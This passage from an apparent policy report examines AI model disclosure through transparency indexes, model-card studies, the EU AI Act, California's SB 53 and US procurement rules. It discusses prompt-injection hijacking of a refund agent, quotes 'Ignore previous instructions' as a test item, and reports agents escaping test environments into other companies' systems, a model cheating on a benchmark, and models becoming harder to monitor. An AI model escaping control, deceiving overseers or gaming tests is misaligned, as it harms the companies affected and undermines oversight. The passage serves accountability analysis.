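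Seven companies wrote their own reports, including all four business-focused ones. Among these seven, the business-focused companies averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36, so effort alone doesn't seem to explain the business-focused companies' lead.

Even so, four companies are too few to show that customer demand is the cause. Amazon scored lower than Google and Anthropic, which serve both markets. One company that declined to take part said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Large customers may also get answers privately under contract, which would not count towards a score or help a small buyer.

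IBM attributes its score to making transparency a guiding principle for its Granite models from the start (IBM Research, *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* likewise concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on incentives shared across the industry. But IBM promotes its score, so it presumably expects some customers to care.

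IBM, like Google, is also a partner of the Stanford centres that host the index. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say the partnerships did not affect the scores. Readers can partly check that claim, because Stanford publishes the criteria and the companies' answers.

### Open weights are not the same as transparency

Transparency is about whether the public can learn how a company built a model, tested it and manages its use. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, isn't necessarily transparent, and only one of the 100 indicators directly measures whether the weights are open.

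The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. Most of the difference comes from IBM, without which the open group averages 39. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30. Writer, a company with a closed flagship model, came second overall.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its architecture but earned only two of the ten points for risks and safeguards, while OpenAI kept o3's weights private and earned seven. A buyer in 2025 could therefore read more about the safety of o3 than of R1. Open weights allowed anyone to test R1 without DeepSeek's permission, but didn't guarantee that anyone would. US government testers later did, and found that agents built on R1 were easy to hijack.

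### The 500 most downloaded models

The index covers 13 large companies, but developers can choose from many more open-weight models on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most downloaded as of 11 January 2026. It is a position paper, which argues for a change in practice, and was presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

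They found that 498 of the models (99.6%) had a model card, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit licence, and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields in the card. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with the model.

The figure for use policies depends heavily on how the researchers treated Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Alibaba has a use policy for Qwen, but the researchers left it out because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would raise the figure from 21.2% to about 40%. Leaving it out is reasonable, since someone who read only the card and licence would not know the policy existed. Most Qwen models also have the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use a model, so it is unclear whether the policy binds anyone.

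Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", but no details of what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. The refund company could not use such a warning to decide whether a clerk should approve each payment.

More popular models did not have more detailed safety documentation. The researchers counted safety-related keywords in each model card and found that downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the counts (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

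### What the keyword counts measure

Counting keywords does not measure quality, because a card with a page of vague warnings would get a higher count than one with a single well-documented failure rate.

Some of the keywords are also too general. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praises a model's "reasoning capabilities" counts as mentioning those risks. The list for environmental impact includes "environment", which often refers to a software setup, and the list for abusive content includes "synthetic", which often describes training data. The researchers report that 256 models mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, but the true number is probably much lower. The 75.2% figure for safety fields may also be too high, because a keyword search is the only measure of safety content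 the paper describes.

False matches make the cards look better than they are, so they do not undermine the complaint that safety documentation is thin. They are a bigger problem for the finding about popularity, because an inaccurate measure of depth can hide a real relationship. An R² of 0.01 is a correlation of 0.1. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in keyword counts reflected real differences in depth, and the rest were noise. The correlation between downloads and real depth could then be as high as

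0.1 / √0.25 = 0.2

which is an R² of 0.04. Popularity would still account for only 4% of the variation in depth, so the conclusion holds unless the keyword counts are almost all noise.

All 500 models in the sample were already popular, so the study also could not show whether poor documentation keeps other models from becoming popular. The earlier analysis of about 32,000 model cards found that having a card moderately increased downloads. Both results can be true if people want some description of a model but are no more likely to download it when developers add detail about safety.

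The downloads also do not contradict the idea that business customers want information. A download requires no contract, and one automated system can download the same model many times. Download counts may therefore be weak evidence of what a paying customer would ask a supplier.

### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. The card focuses on where a model came from and how it behaves in misuse tests.

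| Part of the card | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Identity and setting | Version, type of model, access to tools, size, computing power used in training, intended and unsuitable uses |
| Origins | Base model and exact version, further training, merging with other models, models that supplied training examples or feedback, data sources and licences |
| Source of alignment training | Whether people or other models supplied the feedback at each stage, which models, how much of their feedback people checked, who attacked the model to find faults |
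| Operational safety tests | Observed response to harmful requests, rewording, role play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks; how the developer tested; whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards |
| Benchmark results | Safety scores and methods (optional) |
| Known limits | Observed failures and anything the developer did not test |
| Notice for modified versions | A warning that safety results do not carry over after further training |
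| Related documents | Use policy, licence and technical documentation |

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Developers increasingly use other models to judge answers at this stage, and the new model may pick up the judging models' habits and blind spots. The safety card's part on origins deals with a similar problem. A model trained on a closed model's answers may copy that model's refusals, even though the two share no parameters. A software bill of materials can record the base model, but the safety card also covers this less direct influence.

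The operational part includes a field for the results of attacks. For GLM-5.2, the US government's hijacking tests would supply these entries:

| Item | Entry for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Test set | 31 public attacks, with four attacker tasks and three routes of entry |
| Success rate | 0% |
| Most effective type of attack | None of the public attacks worked |

These entries would be accurate but could give the refund company too much confidence, because GLM-5.2 resisted adapted attacks less well than the closed American models. The field has no line for whether the tester adapted the attacks or which filters and agent software were used. The checklist beside it covers prompts such as "Ignore previous instructions", but has no separate item for instructions hidden in an email. Under known limits, a developer can tick a box saying it did not test the model as an agent.

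### Origins or test results

Chae and colleagues treat numerical benchmarks as optional and a model's origins as more important. They argue that nobody can fully understand a model's safety without knowing which other models influenced it.

The refund company would probably prefer a measured hijacking rate to a record of the model's origins. A model can lose its refusals in further training, so even a complete record does not show how it behaves now. But anyone with the weights can run a hijacking test, while often only the developer knows the origins, and this is the best reason to put origins first. A small developer can also report them at little cost, even if it cannot afford extensive tests.

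Chae and colleagues cite research showing that required disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to help the people they are meant for. But they argue that model cards are for developers, who can make better use of technical information than ordinary consumers can. This distinction is fair, though their template has dozens of boxes, and a small software company may not have anyone who can interpret them all.

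They also accept that developers may report selectively, but expect this to be harder if the card, the use policy and the licence all have to agree. That requirement would expose some contradictions, but a company could repeat the same misleading claim in all three documents. Checks by outside auditors and hosting sites, which they also suggest, would do more to catch false claims.

### Disclosure and safety

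Both audits measured what developers disclose, not whether their models are safe. In the index, a company can earn the point for publishing risk results whether those results are good or bad. A developer that reported a 40% hijacking rate could earn it, while one that measured 0.1% and kept the figure private would not.

Companies that disclose more may still tend to build safer models, since a company has to run safety tests before it can publish the results. Some later tests fit this pattern. Grok cheated far more often than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, and xAI had scored far below Anthropic on the index. Mistral, which also scored low on the index, had the lowest safety score among the models that AIR-BENCH Live judged on their own behaviour. But these are only a few companies, and the index scored older models. The comparisons also leave out IBM, Writer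 and AI21 Labs, the three most transparent companies, so they cannot show whether those companies have the safest models.

IBM scored highest, but a buyer may still learn little from its answer on risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues quote seven results from that answer, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better). The results are for Granite 3.0, although the index scored IBM on Granite 3.3. None of the seven measures whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email, so the refund company would still have to test for that itself.

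## The EU AI Act: what model providers must tell those who build on their models

Companies can decline to answer Stanford's questions, as ten did in 2025. But since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required them to disclose some information about any general-purpose AI model they offer in the EU. Under the Act, the model developer is the "provider" and the company that sells the refund agent is a "downstream provider".

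Article 53 requires model providers to produce two sets of documents, according to the text published by Better Regulation. The first, under Article 53(1)(a), is technical documentation that describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes "the results of its evaluation". The provider must give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers.

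Under Article 53(1)(b), the information that model providers give downstream developers must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the developers to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, which does not list test results.

### What Annex XII gives the refund company

The European Commission's *Annex XII* has eleven items:

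| Item | What the refund company learns |
|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Whether the provider means the model for customer service, or for agents that act alone |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider allows the model to decide on payments |
| 1(c) Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is, and whether to download or rent it |
| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware and software | How the model can work with an order database and a payment tool |
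| 1(e) Versions of related software | Which software versions to install |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Roughly what it would cost to run the model on its own servers |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the agent can read a photograph of a damaged parcel |
| 1(h) Licence | Whether it may fine-tune the model and sell the result |
| 2(a) Technical means of integration | Which instructions and tools it needs to build the agent |
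| 2(b) Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long email thread and the shop's policy fit into one request |
| 2(c) Type, origin and curation of data | Broadly what the provider trained and tested the model on |

Most of these facts help a developer connect the model and stay within its licence. The refund company had 13 questions to settle before giving a model access to a payment system, and Annex XII covers only part of one of them, the question about training data. The annex has no item on the base model, safeguards, known faults or future changes.

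### Which fields go to whom

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter, which Oliver and Bommasani introduce in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains a Model Documentation Form. Tick boxes beside each field show who should receive the answer. These are some of the fields:

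| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, if the provider modified an existing one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range only | Range only |
| Broad types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning and filtering of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
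| Methods of obtaining and selecting data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Checks for unsuitable or biased data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Results of capability or safety tests | No field | No field | No field |

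Providers should give downstream developers the part of the Form meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request its part, stating the legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

The Form gives downstream developers more detail on provenance than Annex XII does, because it includes the model the provider started from. It is less precise about size. Annex XII lists the number of parameters, while the Form gives downstream developers only a range, the highest being "more than a trillion". For data sources, the provider ticks categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The refund company could learn that a provider had crawled the web, but not whether the crawl had picked up a benchmark's tasks and answers.

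It is odd that the Form has no field for test results, since Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes them in the documentation for regulators. The transparency chapter leaves the additional documentation for the most advanced models to the safety chapter. Providers of other models that relied on the Form would still have to keep their evaluation results elsewhere, because the Code cannot remove a duty in the Act.

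### Whether a provider can leave out hijacking results

The provider of a model like GLM-5.2 would meet the minimum in Annex XII by filling in every field for downstream developers fully and truthfully. The refund company would then know the model's maximum input size and licence type, but not how often the model follows an instruction hidden in an email or how easily a user can get past its safeguards.

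It might still have fallen short of Article 53(1)(b), because Annex XII is only a minimum. A developer who is about to let a model read strangers' mail and pay out money can hardly have a good understanding of its limitations without some idea of how often strangers can take control of it. The Code supports this reading. Signatories agree to supply additional information when a downstream developer needs it for a good understanding of limitations relevant to its product, and to do so within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

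The refund company should therefore ask the provider a precise question in writing. It could explain that its agent reads incoming email and can issue refunds, and ask for the provider's attack success rates, the attacks it used and the filters that were on. If the company asked only whether the model was safe, the provider could reply with the kind of general warning that Chae and colleagues found in many model cards.

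A customer who asks a precise question may still not get a number. A provider that has never run a hijacking test has no result to send, and Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to inform customers but not to run a new test for each of them. A provider that has results could answer that the model "may follow instructions in untrusted content", which is true and describes a limitation. Whether that answer gives customers a "good understanding" is open to argument until the Commission or a court interprets the phrase.

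So a provider can probably comply while leaving out results from hijacking and safeguard tests that nobody has asked for. If a developer asks for a figure the provider already has and explains why it matters, refusing to share it would be much harder to justify.

The other half of the duty, which concerns the refund company's own obligations under the Act, helps it less. Since 2 August 2026 the company has had to make sure that shoppers know they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can do that without knowing a failure rate. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, will have heavier obligations and so a stronger claim to detailed results.

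### Secrecy and cost

Article 53(1)(b) also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Code repeats this protection for the additional information that developers request. A provider could reply that its test results are confidential.

This is a good argument for withholding training methods and detailed data sources, which are valuable partly because competitors do not have them, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding a failure rate. Knowing that a model obeyed 3% of hidden instructions would not help a competitor build a better one. The competitor could quote the figure in its advertising, which a provider might reasonably worry about, but the provider could prevent that by sharing the result in confidence. Oliver and Bommasani note that everyone who receives information from the Form must respect its confidentiality. The refund company could still use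 a confidential rate, although it could not show the rate to the shops that buy its agent.

Companies have also attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry position paper, asked the EU to remove or narrow provisions that "add burden without safety gain" and criticized vague terms throughout the AI Act. It also requested a delay of 12 to 24 months for the rules on high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the Act.

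The Form takes little work to fill in. It recommends a length for most written answers, and the recommended lengths for answers meant for downstream developers total about 1,100 words. A provider can write these answers once for all its customers. Collecting the underlying facts takes more work, and running hijacking tests would take even more, but customers would not each have to repeat the tests.

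The complaint about vague terms is stronger, and "good understanding" is a fair example. It leaves providers unsure how much they must disclose and customers unsure how much they can demand. A field for attack success rates, with space to list the attacks and filters used, would make the duty clearer for both. Such a field would also meet EAIF's own standard better than some of the existing ones, since a hijacking rate has more to do with safety than a release date does.

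### Open models and models with systemic risk

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply either set of documents if they meet the Act's conditions. As Arab48 explains, they still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

An exemption makes some sense for information anyone can get from the weights, such as the number of parameters, but less for training data and test results, which the weights do not reveal. If the refund company picked an exempt model, it would lose its right to ask for hijacking results and would have to run the tests itself. Not every open-weight model qualifies. Kimi K2.5's licence, for example, requires some large products to display the model's name, so a regulator might not accept it as free and open-source.

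The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said providers must also have outside experts test very capable models and must monitor those models after release.

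Under these duties, providers will produce far more safety evidence than under Article 53, but they will send it mainly to the AI Office. The duties also concern large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples include incidents with chemical or nuclear material, cyber attacks, manipulation of people, and AI that escapes human control. An email that tricks an agent into paying one improper refund is not a systemic risk, even if it happens to many shops. OpenAI's public system card for Astra gives the refund company much more information about hijacking than the items in Annex XII would.

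### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

A company that changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the result. According to CMS, the Commission's guidance of 18 July 2025 reserves this for changes that significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes a provider if its own training used more than one-third of the compute behind the original model. If B is the compute behind the original and M is the compute behind the modification, the condition is

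M > B / 3, which is the same as M / (M + B) > 1/4

so the modifier's training has to make up more than a quarter of the total.

If Cursor's figures are right, it easily passed this threshold. Cursor says about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, the base model it did not name at launch. That makes M about three times B, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the compute, which puts M at about 17 times the threshold.

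The result relies on shares that Cursor gave in rough public remarks, which nobody outside the company has checked. Cursor may also count compute differently from the Commission, for example in how it treats the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. But a modest error would not change the result, because Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if Cursor had overstated its compute relative to the base model's by a factor of nine.

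The compute guideline is also only an indication of whether a change is significant. Cursor's tests give mixed evidence of a significant change, since Composer 2 scored far higher than Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's private benchmark but barely beat Moonshot's own figure for Kimi on a public one. Finally, Composer 2 would have to count as a general-purpose model, even though Cursor trained it for coding, and Cursor would have to place it on the EU market. Selling the editor there would be enough, because a company places a model on the EU market when it sells a product there that uses the model.

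If Cursor is a provider, its duties cover only its modification. It would have to add its new data sources and training methods to Moonshot's documentation. If it used the Form, it would also list Kimi K2.5 as the base model. But the Form goes to companies that build AI systems on Composer 2. A programmer who only writes code in Cursor is a user, and Article 53(1)(b) would not have entitled them to learn what the base model was in March 2026.

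Cursor might even have systemic-risk duties. If the Commission adds the base model's compute to the compute for the modification, Composer 2's total is four times the base model's, which exceeds 10²⁵ operations if the base model took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Cursor's percentages alone don't show whether it did, because they don't give the absolute amount of compute.

Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below the threshold. Suppose the refund company trains DeepSeek V4 Pro further on 100,000 old emails of 1,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in all. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, and V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters:

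6 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

If the company does not know how much compute DeepSeek used, it can use a threshold of one-third of 10²³, the amount above which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. That threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than 1,000 times what the company used, so the company would remain a downstream provider and keep its right to information.

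### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also names Anthropic and Mistral as signatories. X, whose sister company xAI makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the Code.

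Article 53 applies to all of these providers. But Meta and X have not promised to answer a developer's questions within 14 days, because that promise is in the transparency chapter, which neither signed. A company that built its agent on Grok or one of Meta's models would have to rely on the Act's more general wording.

The European Commission says it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. A signatory that completes the Form is therefore in a fairly comfortable position, even if it volunteers no safety results. It is not immune, however, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

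### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce providers' duties under Article 53. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market in August 2025 have a longer transition period.

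*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can test a model. The Commission can require access to the weights, the source code and the servers hosting the model, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. It can also tell the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, which would prevent the provider from collecting the test questions and training the next version on them. The results would help the refund company only if the Commission published them.

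The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and to use its enforcement powers only where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents model providers and so is in a good position to know, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests, and that Virkkunen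 had posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend. That weekend began on 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's date.

Accounts also differ on whether companies had to reply. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them formal and binding. Both can be right, because a company that receives a simple request about an AI system does not have to answer, whereas Mondaq explains that a model provider risks a fine if it ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. Virkkunen had said earlier that such requests would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A request is only a preliminary step and does not mean that the company has broken the law.

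According to Mondaq, some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, and covered those summaries and copyright. Neither set of requests covered what providers tell downstream developers.

Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that by 9 November the Commission had received all the replies and was analysing them. Three days earlier, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them, which incidents affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission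 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in Astra.

The companies may dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach, but Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The dispute matters to customers because a fault found in a provider's internal tests may also affect the product they rent.

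Virkkunen said that providers had reported incidents to the Commission, but that the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some incidents from the press. Downstream developers have even less information, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to regulators, but Annex XII has no item on telling customers about them.

### Complaining about a supplier

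Article 89 gives downstream developers the right to complain to the AI Office about a model provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened just before the enforcement powers took effect. A complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to inform downstream developers. The complainant fills in a form, explains why it counts as a downstream provider, names the rule it thinks the model provider has broken and sends the evidence by email.

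The refund company could use this channel if its supplier refused to share hijacking results. Its best evidence would be a precise written request and the supplier's reply, or proof that a signatory had not answered within 14 days. If the Commission opened proceedings because of the complaint and later wanted to close them, it would first have to let the company give its views.

But the company would have to complain under its own name about a supplier it depends on. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that a provider can read the file to defend itself, and that the Commission retains personal data from the file for ten years after closing the case. A small company might reasonably decide that changing suppliers is safer. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional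 connection to a provider, such as its staff.

The AI Office also has few people to deal with complaints. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Uuk reports that civil-society groups and researchers have since called for more capacity to check what those providers declare about their compute and test results. These are sensible priorities for preventing large-scale harm, but a complaint about one missing hijacking rate would probably have to wait.

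## United States rules: public reports in California and contract terms for federal buyers

California requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish a report with each new model. The federal government requires documents from companies that want to sell it language models. The company that sells the refund agent can read the reports published under California's rule, but it has no federal contract that would let it demand the documents.

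### What California requires developers to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026 and describes it as the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

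AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

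Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. The framework is a separate public document where the company explains how it identifies and reduces such risks.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

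Theft by false pretences is one of the listed crimes, so a fraud by an autonomous agent could count in principle. But if the average refund were $50, the fraud would have to involve more than

$1,000,000,000 / $50 = 20 million refunds

in one incident. A hijacking problem could bankrupt the refund company and still be far too small for the Act.

Developers can remove details from a report to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike benchmark tables, these reports therefore give readers some idea of what the developer withheld.

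The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish the basic report, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### Which models the Act covers

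A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A large developer is one that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

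DeepSeek V4 Pro is probably below the compute threshold. At six operations per token for each of its 49 billion active parameters, the number of training tokens D would have to satisfy

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × D > 10²⁶, so D > 3.4 × 10¹⁴

or about 340 trillion tokens. Developers of open-weight models have usually reported training on tens of trillions at most. The estimate leaves out the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, but these would have to take several times as much compute as the rest of the training to change the result.

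*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends choosing them to suit the purpose of a rule. A compute threshold suits a law about catastrophes fairly well, because the most dangerous models have generally taken the most compute to train. It suits the refund company's purposes badly, because open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the leading closed ones in Gray Swan's tests, but many are probably too small for the Act to cover. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

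### What the refund company could learn from a report

A system card counts as a transparency report under the Act if it contains the required items, so OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful example. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training compute, but a frontier model is presumably above the threshold.

| The refund company's question | What the Act requires | What OpenAI's card adds |
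|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model, from which base and on what data? | The developer's website | A general description of the data, with no datasets named |
| How often does it obey instructions hidden in email? | Nothing | Results of attacks by OpenAI and Gray Swan |
| How often does it pay the wrong sum? | Nothing | Rates of unauthorised transactions, but no test of refund amounts |
| Which safety tests did the developer run? | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Many tests of ordinary behaviour |
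| Has anyone else tested the model? | The extent of outside involvement | Named testers and some of their results |
| When will the model change? | Nothing in advance, and a new report with a substantial modification | No section on changes or retirement |

The Act requires almost none of the information in the card that would help the refund company. It encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures. OpenAI could drop the hijacking results from its next card and still comply, as long as its assessment of catastrophic risk did not rely on them.

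The Act would not have revealed the origin of Cursor's Composer 2 either, even if it had covered a model of that size, because developers do not have to name a base model in the report. The EU's Model Documentation Form includes an entry for it.

The rule on modified versions depends partly on the developer's judgement. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial enough to require a new report. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to have only a subtle effect, so it might not have published anything under a similar rule.

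Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but the Act does not require them to tell customers. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model paid thousands of improper refunds, the developer would probably not have to report it. Individual reports are also exempt from California's public-records law. The office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, but customers won't be able to tell from them whether their own supplier was involved.

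### Documents that federal agencies must request

On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies spend and manage money, issued memorandum M-26-04. It carries out President Trump's executive order requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends it.

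OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, every agency that buys a language model must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

Model developers already publish much of this. OMB notes that cards often summarise training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores, but does not specify which results they must include. A card with high coding scores and no hijacking results could apparently meet OMB's minimum.

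If its planned use calls for more information, an agency can make requests at an enhanced level. It can ask for details of training that affects factual accuracy, the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask which parts of training took place outside the United States, and in which country. An agency considering Composer 2 in March 2026 could have used that question to learn about the Chinese base model before Cursor's customers did.

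Even the enhanced level leaves out much of what the refund company wants to know. OMB tells agencies to focus on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. It mentions red-teaming as a way to find biased output, but does not mention attacks hidden in email. Contracts produce information about the risks the buyer cares about, and the federal government's main concern here was political bias.

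Many agencies buy models from resellers or as part of another company's software. OMB tells agencies to consider, when they apply the rules, that such a vendor may have less information than the developer and that how much it can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. At the enhanced level, a vendor that did not develop the model may also have to disclose any system prompts, filters or fine-tuning it added. This would answer the refund company's question about whether other firms in the chain had added their own instructions.

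Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB also advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Free, open-source models are exempt, as in the EU, but agencies should still check them before use.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

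The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for the federal government, put some of these ideas into a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, and issued the final text on 28 September 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October and that contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its usual rules, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking.

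The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It generally does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Its deadlines for notices, which Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describe, come closest to what the refund company would want from its own supplier:

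| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| It plans a material change, such as replacing the model | 30 days in advance |
| The model's provider announces the model's retirement | Within five business days of the provider's notice |
| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias, or makes the model less accurate or effective | Within seven days |
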